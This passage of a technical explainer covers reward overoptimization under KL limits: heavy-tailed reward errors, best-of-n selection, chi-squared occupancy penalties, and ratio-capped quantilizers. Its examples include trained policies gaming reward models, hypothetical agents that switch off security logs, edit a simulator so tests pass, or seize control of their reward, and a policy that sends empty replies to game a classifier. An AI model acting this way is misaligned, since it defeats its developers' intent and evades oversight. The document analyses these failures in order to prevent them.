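By contrast, Theorem 2 shows that if Q is light-tailed and KL(P‖Q) is bounded, the mean of P is also bounded, and the difference between the means of P and Q goes to zero as the KL divergence does.

If reward errors follow a bell curve, a KL budget of K nats limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations, as argued earlier. That is 0.4 standard deviations at 0.08 nats and 0.017 at 0.00015 nats. In the Pareto example, the gain was 20 at both KL values.

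The next table shows why the dividing line is the exponential tail. For four tails, it gives the KL divergence from raising the chance of a reward error above t to 10/t.

| Pr(X > t) before | KL at t = 1,000 | KL at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (Pareto) | 0.08 | 0.00015 |
| e^(−√t) | 0.26 | 0.0099 |
| e^(−t) (exponential) | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Bell curve with standard deviation 1 | about 5,000 | about 5 million |

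The mean rises by at least about 10 in every case. Under the two heavy tails, the KL divergence needed for this falls towards zero as t grows. Under the exponential it settles at 10 nats, and under the bell curve it keeps growing, so raising the mean through rarer, more extreme outputs requires more and more KL divergence.

An exponential tail counts as light, and a KL budget still limits the mean. A KL penalty does so only if β is larger than the scale of the exponential, which is 1 in the table. With a smaller β, the penalized objective has no maximum.

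### From distributions to language models

Theorems 1 and 2 concern distributions of numbers, but a language model produces text one token at a time. Theorem 3 extends the failure to language models. If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and ε > 0 there is a policy π with

E[U under π] > M and KL(π‖π_ref) < ε

The proof relies on the fact that appending a given token to a text always produces the same new text, and that the reward depends only on the finished text. The construction multiplies the probability of every output that scores above t by the same factor. Outputs with the same reward keep their relative frequencies, so the divergence between the original and new output distributions equals the divergence between their reward distributions, which is tiny by Theorem 1. A model can reproduce the new output distribution by giving each token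 its probability under that distribution, given the text so far.

Suppose the utility V is light-tailed and the error X makes the proxy heavy-tailed. As the KL divergence goes to zero, the proxy reward can grow without limit, but by Theorem 2 the utility can be no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

In this result, "catastrophic" means that the trained model is only about as good as the model it started from, so the developers lose the benefit of training. If V is also light-tailed for very bad outputs, a tiny KL divergence can't make the model much worse either. But Theorem 1 applies equally to −V. If the reference model very occasionally does enormous damage, such as deleting a company's data, and the amount of damage is heavy-tailed, a model with almost no KL divergence from it could do far more damage on average.

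### When optimization does help

Theorem 4 gives conditions under which a KL penalty works. Suppose that U = X + V has a continuous distribution, that X and V are both light-tailed, and that V has no upper limit. Let π*(β) be the optimal policy under a penalty with coefficient β. Then

E[V under π*(β)] → ∞ as β → 0

The theorem also requires X and V to be independent. The formal statement leaves this out, but the paper's discussion includes it.

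The optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by exp(U/β) = exp(X/β) · exp(V/β). When the error X and the utility V are independent, the factor for X adds to the KL divergence but does not change the distribution of V, so V improves exactly as if it were the whole reward. If V is normally distributed with variance σ², its mean rises by σ²/β.

The limit as β goes to 0 makes sense only if an optimal policy exists at every small β, which requires tails lighter than every exponential. A normal distribution meets this condition. If utility V and error X are exponential with means 1 and 2, then as β falls toward 2, mean utility rises to 2 while mean error grows without bound. No optimal policy exists once β reaches 2.

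### Selecting high scores instead of penalizing KL

Theorems 5 and 6 leave out KL divergence, so they help show whether heavy tails cause trouble only because of how KL measures distance. They assume that a developer samples outputs from the reference model and keeps those with U ≥ t, and they describe the average utility of the remaining outputs as t grows.

In Theorem 5, the error X is independent of V and subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two samples is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. V must have a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than X. Then

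E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

In the heavy-tailed case, strict selection ends up choosing outputs that are no better than average. In Theorem 6, X is again independent of V, but X's tail falls so fast that Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) goes to zero as t increases. If V has a finite mean and no upper limit, E[V | X + V > t] then grows without limit.

The tail of the error distribution determines how much higher quality raises an output's chance of selection. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and the error follows the Pareto distribution. An output with V = 2 needs an error of at least 998, while one with V = 0 needs at least 1,000. The first is only 0.4% more likely to pass, so selection barely favours quality. If the error instead follows a standard bell curve and the threshold is 10, the better output needs an error of at least 8 rather than 10, which makes it about 80 million times more likely to pass.

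Mild selection can still improve utility when errors are heavy-tailed. If utility V follows a standard normal distribution and the error follows a Pareto distribution, V averages about 0.2 among outputs that score above 10, but only about 0.002 among those that score above 1,000.

Kwa and his co-authors saw a similar rise and fall when they simulated best-of-n, with n up to 65,536 and true quality V independent of the error X. In most runs V had twice the standard deviation of X, so most of the variation in the proxy came from real quality. With bell-curve errors, utility rose steadily with n. They also tested three heavy-tailed errors, each with two distributions for V. Utility peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of these six cases, and only near the top of the range in the sixth. With a Lévy-distributed error, which has an extremely heavy tail, utility never rose much above its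 starting level. The peaks between 100 and 1,000 came at moderate KL divergences, since best-of-100 and best-of-1,000 correspond to only about 3.6 and 5.9 nats.

### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

The error X is hard to measure because doing so requires the true utility, so the researchers measured the distribution of U instead. If U is light-tailed, X very probably is too, although heavy tails in X and V could in principle cancel.

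On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model based on Pythia gave approximately bell-shaped scores. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, were ambiguous on random tokens, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, Starling's scores looked approximately bell-shaped. This is better evidence than the random-token result because a working language model is a more realistic reference model than one that produces random tokens.

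One test used the Hill estimator, which measures how far the largest samples spread out on a logarithmic scale. For a Pareto-like tail, the estimate settles at a constant as the number of samples included varies (0.5 for the tail 1/t²). For Starling on Llama's texts, it did not settle.

Random sampling rarely finds the highest-scoring outputs, so the team also searched for them. Their algorithm, accelerated coordinate gradient, repeatedly changes tokens in a sequence to raise its score. After 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens, the best sequence had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for Llama's own texts. (The paper prints the average without its minus sign, but this is inconsistent with its other figures.) Llama would produce the best sequence with probability about e^(−1340).

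Suppose a policy behaves like Llama 99% of the time and produces this sequence the other 1%. Its KL divergence is 0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,340), or 13.35 nats, and its average reward rises by about 0.026. A policy that sampled only from the best one in 630,000 of Llama's own outputs would have the same KL divergence, and if rewards followed a bell curve, its average would rise by about five standard deviations. The adversarial sequence adds little reward for its KL because its score is modest and its probability under Llama is tiny. In a low-KL failure, extreme scores have to come from outputs that the reference model produces at least occasionally, because the KL an exploit adds depends on the logarithm of its initial rarity.

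Later measurements are mostly consistent with light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that reward distributions across prompts and models are often skewed in the middle, but that their upper tails closely follow a bell curve. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts, so they had to create heavy tails to study by altering the rewards or attacking the reward model with unusual token sequences.

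These measurements are easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) estimated a tail index for a toxicity classifier's scores on texts from four language models. The index is positive for Pareto-like tails, zero for tails that fall roughly exponentially or faster without a ceiling, and negative when values have a hard maximum. The raw scores, which are probabilities between 0 and 1, gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, but they looked very heavy-tailed only because they piled up near 1. After a transformation that removed the ceiling, the estimates ranged from about 0 to −0.18.

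Small samples also gave misleading results. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise its tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Although Zhou tested toxicity scores rather than reward models, a reward model that outputs probabilities could produce the same false alarm.

A tail-index estimate can also miss a heavy tail. The tail e^(−√t) in the table above is heavy enough for Theorem 1, but its tail index is zero, the same as a bell curve's. An index near zero therefore rules out Pareto-like tails but not every heavy tail. A sample of 30,000 also reveals little about outputs that occur once in a million. Training may still encounter them, since the 2019 OpenAI runs sampled two million outputs each.

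### Light tails are not enough

Light tails protect the utility only if the errors are also independent of it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors are dependent but average zero at every level of utility. The utility V follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. An output outside that range can score 10 only if V = 10, which essentially never happens, while an output inside it needs an error of about five standard deviations. Almost all the highest scores therefore come from outputs with V between −1 and 1. The paper gives the limit of average utility as 0, but it should be 1, because outputs with V near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score. With either limit, stricter selection eventually stops raising average utility, even though the errors are light-tailed.

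Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found a similar pattern in real reward models. They used recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a language model and a problem, with problems mostly from mathematics and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more.

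If both sets of scores are bell curves, best-of-n first improves and then gets worse whenever the incorrect answers have the lower mean (μ_w < μ_c) and the larger standard deviation (σ_w > σ_c). The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

Suppose correct answers score 2 points higher on average than incorrect ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the incorrect answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 3,000, which corresponds to 7 nats of KL divergence. If it is 1.2, n* is e^50, far too large to reach in practice. A modest change in the spread of a reward model's scores for wrong answers therefore determines whether overoptimization appears at practical sample sizes. Yano and colleagues also show that a heavy tail can be harmless if it belongs mainly to the correct answers.

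These results help explain why the gold reward fell with heavy optimization in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, although the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and utility probably explains the fall, since an output that exploits a reward model's errors may have features that make it worse. They also say the OpenAI reward models used in those experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors.

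### Would training find these policies?

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that bad policies with low divergence exist, but not that training finds them. The researchers acknowledge this, and think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence both grow under an ordinary KL penalty, in which case utility could grow too.

They expect the failure to be more likely in two other cases. If the objective is a bounded function of the average proxy reward minus the KL divergence, the reward term can grow only up to a limit, so the best policies drive the divergence, and with it any gain in utility, towards zero. If developers instead cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to reach a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, the policy has to divide a fixed amount of divergence between better answers and hacking. If utility is normally distributed, a divergence of 0.08 nats can raise its average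 by at most 0.4 standard deviations. When reward errors are heavy-tailed, the same divergence can raise the average proxy reward by an amount limited only by the most extreme outputs.

Training can only reinforce outputs that it samples. In the Pareto example, a run of two million outputs would contain about two that score above 1,000, so training could reach the policy in the middle row of the first table. It could not reach the policy in the last row, because only one output in a trillion scores above a million. A realistic failure is therefore milder than the theorem allows, but it still raises reward by 20 points at a KL divergence of 0.08 nats.

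A policy can also reach extreme rewards in small steps. The researchers showed this by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO. They treated a reward model's score as the true utility and formed the proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted the KL penalty to steer the divergence towards a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the outputs were reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later, they used "the" a very large number of times, and the proxy reward exceeded one billion. The adaptive penalty did not prevent this, although the paper doesn't report what divergence the model reached.

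They did not clip the rewards in this run, and they note that clipping would have prevented the result. GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation should also help, because a single output that scores far above an otherwise equal group gets the same advantage whether it scored 10 or a billion. The model still learns to produce that output more often, but a more extreme score does not reinforce it more strongly.

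### Rewards with a maximum

The simplest reply to Theorem 1 is to use a reward with an upper limit, since a bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed. If rewards lie within a range of width R, a standard inequality (Pinsker's) limits the gain from K nats of divergence to

R · √(K/2)

Clipping the Pareto rewards at 10 leaves a range of 9, so a KL limit of 0.08 nats allows the mean reward to rise by at most about 1.8. Without clipping, the increase has no limit.

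Papers sometimes describe bounded rewards as heavy-tailed in another sense. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) takes proxy rewards r between 0 and 1 and applies the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − r), which grows without limit as r approaches 1. The estimate describes how quickly outputs become rarer near the maximum score. The reward itself never exceeds 1, so Theorem 1 does not apply.

Clipping has a drawback when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits and losses are occasionally extreme. If developers clip its rewards, the agent has no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one.

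A pass-or-fail reward has a maximum, so the failures in Theorems 1, 3 and 5 can't occur. Theorem 2's conclusion that a small KL divergence allows only a small gain carries over. An exploit that starts in one of every 10,000 outputs can reach about 1.9% of outputs at a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, and 0.03% at 0.00015 nats.

The favourable results in Theorems 4 and 6 do not apply to pass-or-fail rewards, because they require a utility with no upper limit and an error independent of it. When a test suite returns 0 or 1 and a patch either works or doesn't, the error depends on the utility: it can be +1 only if the patch is broken, because a working patch cannot score above 1. For these rewards, the theory of tails does not establish whether a KL limit will work, and the protection depends on the thresholds calculated earlier.

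Some programmatic rewards, however, have no maximum. Suppose, in an invented example, that a coding model's reward is the factor by which it speeds up a program. Honest improvements earn 2 or 3, but a patch that returns a stored answer without doing the calculation might earn 10,000. If the starting model produces such a patch once in 10,000 outputs, keeping it to 1% of outputs takes a β of about 2,200. A penalty that strong would also stop the model from learning honest improvements, because an extra reward of 1 would increase an output's odds by only 0.05%. Capping the speed-up factor, or rewarding its logarithm, would help more than adjusting β.

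### Catastrophe without heavy tails

A maximum on the reward doesn't rule out disaster if nothing limits how hard the policy optimizes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that chooses among policies to reach outcomes with a high proxy reward, in a setting where the true reward always lies between −1 and 1.

They compare an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designers' wishes with a highly capable agent that pursues a goal unrelated to those wishes. The first achieves little but does little harm, and its best average reward is called the contemporary value. The second could rearrange the world in ways that destroy most of what people value, and its average reward, the primordial value, is close to zero. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two values. A follow-up paper,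 *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), describes such an outcome as undoing benefits that past human activity produced.

In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes increase its reward but also the risk of a major blackout.

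Their main theorem gives the least information that the proxy must contain about the true reward if a fully capable agent is to avoid catastrophe:

bits ≥ (1/p) · KL[ Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(b) ]

Here V† is the safety threshold, b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that the agent could bring about any one outcome. Bern(v) is a coin flip that lands heads with probability v. If V† is 0.5, b is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the KL term is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

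That amount of information is easy to supply, so the theorem is alarming only if safe outcomes are much rarer than this. Marklund et al. think they are. They suggest that in the grid example, specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and covering every contingency might take millions or billions of safe outcomes. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so a reward model can't use what it learns about one outcome to predict the reward of another. An extension allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes, but a reward model that also generalizes well across groups could need far less information.

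A KL limit can help in this setting. The researchers maximize λ times the expected proxy reward minus the KL divergence from the best uninformed policies, so λ plays the role of 1/β. They prove that if some of those policies turn out better than others, then however little information the proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy and some λ give a higher true reward than the contemporary value. They call this Goldilocks' law because too much optimization leads to catastrophe but the right amount is useful. The heavy-tailed failure cannot arise here because they assume finitely many policies and outcomes, so the proxy reward has a maximum. The theorem only guarantees that a good combination of proxy and λ exists, and a developer with a particular proxy still has to find out whether any strength of the limit makes it safe and useful.

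## Can a model stay close to its reference in KL and still behave very differently?

A policy's behaviour can change a great deal at a low KL divergence even without heavy-tailed reward errors. Gao and colleagues point out that a tiny, well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent works on a company's servers, and the reference model switches off the security logs in one of every million tasks. If training raises this rate to one in 100, the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats. This matches the Pareto example, where outputs scoring above 1,000 became more common by the same factor. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day would go from switching off the logs once every 100 days to 100 times a day.

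### Small changes that add up over many steps

When an agent acts over many steps, each action affects the situations it meets later. A common way to keep the agent near its reference is to penalize the divergence between their action probabilities in each situation, averaged over the steps. This average can stay small even when the agent ends up in situations the reference would almost never reach.

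Suppose a device chooses between a slightly higher and a slightly lower dose of insulin 400 times. The reference policy picks each half the time, and the trained policy picks the lower dose 60% of the time. The KL divergence between them is 0.02 nats per decision. In total, the trained policy gives about 240 lower doses. The reference averages 200, with a standard deviation of 10, and would give 240 or more in fewer than one in 20,000 sets of 400 decisions.

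In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found the same problem in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measured health risk, while the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. One trained policy had action probabilities close to the reference policy's and tended to give only slightly less insulin, but its patients' typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range.

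The researchers therefore compare occupancy measures, the lists of state-action frequencies that the early-stopping rule also used:

μ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ_t γ^t · 1{s_t = s and a_t = a} ]

Here s is a state, a is an action, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The term 1{…} is 1 when the agent takes action a in state s at step t, and 0 otherwise.

A penalty on the average action divergence provably can't guarantee that a policy's true reward stays above the reference policy's. This holds for a broad family of divergences, however the penalty is scaled. Suppose an agent can move from a good state to a bad one that it can never leave, and the proxy reward wrongly favours the bad state. With γ = 0.99, the reference policy makes this move with a probability of 1% per step. A policy that makes it with a probability of 2% has a KL divergence from the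 reference of only 0.004 nats per step in the good state, but the share of discounted time spent in the bad state rises from a half to two-thirds. If γ approaches 1 and both probabilities shrink in proportion to 1 − γ, the divergence per step approaches zero while the shift in time spent hardly changes.

The weakness comes from averaging the divergence over steps. The KL divergence between the states that two policies reach at any step can't exceed the sum of their action divergences up to that step. In the insulin example that sum is 8 nats, so a tight limit on the total would have prevented the drift.

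### The chi-squared limit

Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable proxy as one that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Optimization can break this correlation by taking the policy to states that the reference rarely visits. In their traffic simulator, for example, the proxy is the average speed of all cars and the true reward depends on commuting time. The two are correlated among ordinary drivers. A policy trained on the proxy made a car stop on the slip road and block everyone behind it, so that motorway traffic could move faster.

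To limit such departures, they use the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures:

χ²(μ_π‖μ_ref) = E[ μ_π(s,a)/μ_ref(s,a) − 1 ]

Chi-squared divergence and KL can both be written as averages over the state-action pairs that the trained policy visits. Chi-squared averages the ratio of a pair's frequency under the trained policy to its frequency under the reference, minus 1, while KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. If a pair has become 10,000 times more common, each visit to it counts as 9.2 in the KL average and about 10,000 in the chi-squared average.

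Their main theorem bounds the true reward from below:

(gain in true reward)/σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in proxy reward)/σ_P − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

Gains are measured relative to the reference policy, and σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. The proof rescales both rewards to have mean zero and standard deviation one, and defines the error as the proxy minus r times the true reward. Under the reference policy, this error has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Any part of the proxy gain beyond the largest possible shift in the error must therefore come from true reward.

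Suppose r is 0.9 and χ² is 1. The error can then account for at most 0.44 standard deviations of proxy gain, so a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.4. At a χ² of 100, the error could account for 4.4 standard deviations, so a proxy gain smaller than that doesn't guarantee any true gain.

The bound requires only finite variances, so it covers many heavy-tailed errors for which a KL limit fails, though not the Pareto example, whose variance is infinite. It also assumes that the new policy never does anything the reference would never do. The theorem suggests a penalty strength of σ_P · √(1 − r²), which is larger for a less reliable proxy. To estimate r, a developer has to measure the true reward on some of the reference policy's behaviour.

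Maximizing this bound can't push the true reward below the reference policy's, because staying at the reference already gives a bound of zero. But it may not raise the true reward either. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where the bound never rises above zero even though a better policy exists.

### Chi-squared and KL in practice

Occupancy measures are hard to compute in realistic environments. The researchers trained a small network to tell the current policy's states and actions from the reference's, and used its output to estimate the ratio between the two occupancy measures. They clipped the resulting penalty to keep training stable, which weakens it for the most unusual behaviour.

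They tested a language model and four simulators. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy reward omits their political cost. In the small tomato garden, a robot earns proxy reward by standing at a sprinkler, where it sees every plant as watered. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
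|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Penalizing occupancy instead of actions mattered most in the glucose simulator, where the action penalty left patients no better off than the reference policy did. Using chi-squared instead of KL mattered most in the tomato garden and made little difference to glucose control. When the researchers compared only the states visited, KL did slightly better than chi-squared in the pandemic simulator. The evidence for limiting occupancy is therefore stronger than the evidence for using chi-squared.

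These results also use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers chose by true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward has to guess the strength, and a bad guess can give much worse results. In the traffic simulator, a KL penalty on actions with a coefficient of 0.0001 left the score at −45.7, while a coefficient of 0.00025 raised it to −1.3.

For a chatbot, we can treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Only one sequence of tokens then leads to each state, so the KL divergence over actions equals the KL divergence over occupancy. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ once developers train models over conversations of several turns or with tools.

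Their language-model test therefore compared only KL with chi-squared. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy against a 70-million-parameter reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The reference policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty cut this to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, a small difference. Chi-squared's benefit was clearer in how consistent the results were across five seeds. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained policies with the reference, those trained with chi-squared won 52.0% to 54.0% of comparisons. Those trained with KL won 11.9% to 53.8%, because one of the five runs hacked the reward model despite the penalty. One failure in five runs is weak evidence of a general difference.

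### A reference model that is unsure what people would do

All these limits concern distance from a reference model, but developers usually want the trained model to stay close to something the reference only approximates, such as the behaviour of careful people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close in KL to a model of people without being close to the people themselves.

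Suppose a person never switches off security logs, and a model trained to imitate that person does so once in a million tasks. The KL divergence of the person from the model, which imitation training makes small, is about 0.000001 nats. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the person, because the policy sometimes switches off security logs and the person never does.

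The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every program that might describe the person it imitates. It averages the programs' predictions, giving more weight to shorter programs and to those that better predict the person's past actions.

Take any program that fits the data. It has a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on acts to maximize the reward. No past data can distinguish the two. If the twin takes Δ more bits to write down, it has 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original, so at least about that share of the imitator's prediction goes to maximizing the reward after the event. A policy that waits for the event and then maximizes reward has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most

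Δ · ln 2 nats

for everything it does afterwards. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 where this argument multiplies by it.) Thirty additional bits would cost at most 21 nats. Δ is small when the reward function and the event are simple to describe, and it doesn't depend on how long the policy acts after the event.

More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and the researchers prove that this process is extraordinarily slow. The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that no one could build, and it shows that such policies exist but not that training finds them. It also assumes that developers worry about near-maximal reward itself, which an agent might achieve by, for example, taking control of how its reward is set.

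### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in a real model, the team used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, as both the reference model and the simulated student in a conversation. They trained a policy to write the teacher's lines. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

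They first tried an ordinary KL penalty but could not find a good fixed coefficient. Either the policy discovered a high-reward strategy and the penalty became negligible relative to the reward, or the penalty was so strong that the policy learned nothing. They therefore built the policy so that its total KL divergence over a conversation could not exceed a set budget. They trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

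With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to send empty replies. The student then replied with nothing too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The first few empty replies used most of the KL budget. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to more empty replies, so each further one added very little KL. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used almost its whole budget in the same way but produced empty replies less reliably.

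With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can do in every conversation something that its reference model does in only one of e^10, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one of 22,000 conversations in the training data. If they are right, the policy was further in KL from the people who wrote the data than from the reference model. They did not measure this, and Mixtral's habit of continuing any pattern in its context may explain why the silences added little KL just as well as its uncertainty about people does.

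GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original model's to the 10-nat policies' 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policies' 89% of the time. It preferred the 10-nat policies' transcripts to the 20-nat policies' in 82% of comparisons.

Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had a lower KL divergence per token. With a budget of 10 nats, empty replies were still about as frequent as in shorter conversations, and with 20 nats they were more frequent, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. The researchers advise developers to consider total KL rather than KL per token.

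They also propose a different reference model, a pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis about the person that remains plausible. If three plausible hypotheses put the chance of switching off the logs at 0, 0.1% and 1%, the imitator puts it at 0. As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so a model that stays within a KL limit of the imitator also stays within that limit of the person.

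The imitator takes the lowest value for every action, so its probabilities can add up to less than one, and it asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and others proved in earlier work that these requests become rare over time, but nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. The team suggests that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but hesitates to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible.

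### Capping the probability ratio

A stricter limit is to forbid the trained model from making any output more than k times as likely as it is under the reference model. If harm(y) is the damage that output y does, and is never negative, then

E_π[harm] = Σ_y π(y) · harm(y) ≤ k · Σ_y π_ref(y) · harm(y) = k · E_ref[harm]

If the policy can make no output more than k times as likely as the reference model does, its expected harm is at most k times the reference model's. This holds however the proxy is wrong, and developers don't need to know which outputs are harmful. Suppose switching off the logs costs the company $1 million and the reference model does it once in a million tasks, for an average cost of $1 per task. A cap of 100 keeps the policy's average cost to at most $100 per task. The policy described at the start of this section, which has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, costs an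 average of $10,000 per task.

The policy that earns the most proxy reward under this cap is a quantilizer, which ranks the reference model's outputs by proxy reward and samples at random from the top 1/k. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organization. MIRI's announcement of her paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Best-of-n sampling obeys the same kind of cap, with k = n, because any output is at most n times as likely to appear in n samples as in one.

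The cap must apply to whole outputs or whole episodes. In the insulin example, no single decision becomes more than 1.2 times as likely, but over 400 decisions these ratios can multiply to 1.2^400, a 32-digit number.

The drawback is that the policy can't learn anything its reference model almost never does. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a forum post, gives the example of an AI that can solve a Sudoku but not in the way a person would. If the reference model imitates how a person fills in the grid, it will rarely produce a solution, and a quantilizer built on it will usually fail too unless it samples from a tiny top fraction. On the harder of the two bugs used earlier, where the reference model finds an honest fix once in 100,000 attempts, a cap of 100 allows honest fixes in at most 0.1% of attempts.

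Even on familiar tasks, the cap gives up some reward. If rewards follow a bell curve, sampling from the top 1% raises the average by 2.7 standard deviations and has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. The best policy with the same KL budget would raise the average by 3.0 standard deviations.

### Three limits on one case

The output that goes from one in a million to one in 100 looks very different under the three measures. They belong to one family, the Rényi divergences, which allows a comparison on a single scale:

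D_a = ln( Σ_y π(y)^a · π_ref(y)^(1−a) ) / (a − 1)

The Rényi divergence D_a becomes the KL divergence as a approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at a = 2, and becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as a goes to infinity. D_a never decreases as a increases, so the same limit in nats is stricter at a higher a.

| Measure | Value | Rényi divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.08 nats | 0.08 |
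| Chi-squared divergence | about 100 | 4.6 |
| Largest probability ratio | 10,000 | 9.2 |

A fair comparison also has to account for how much useful learning each limit allows. In the next table, each limit is just loose enough for the model to reach a 90% rate of honest fixes, first on the easier bug, where the rate starts at 20%, and then on the harder one, where it starts at 0.001%. The table shows how common the one-in-a-million output could become on another prompt under the same limit.

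| Limit | Setting for the easier bug | Rare output could reach | Setting for the harder bug | Rare output could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.1 nats | 11% | 10 nats | 77% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 3.1 | 0.18% | 81,000 | 28% |
| Probability ratio | 4.5 | 0.00045% | 90,000 | 9% |

On the easier bug, the ratio cap is far safer for the same amount of learning. On the harder bug, no setting that lets the model learn the fix protects much against the harmful behavior, because the fix is nearly as rare as that behavior at the start.

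Long outputs make the stricter limits harder to use. In the earlier example of 100 harmless style choices, which added 37 nats of KL divergence, the probability ratios multiply to about 10^25, and the chi-squared divergence reaches about 10^21. A cap of 100 on exact wording would rule out almost any change of style. A developer could apply the cap to what an output does, such as whether it touches the logs, but would have to decide in advance which actions matter.
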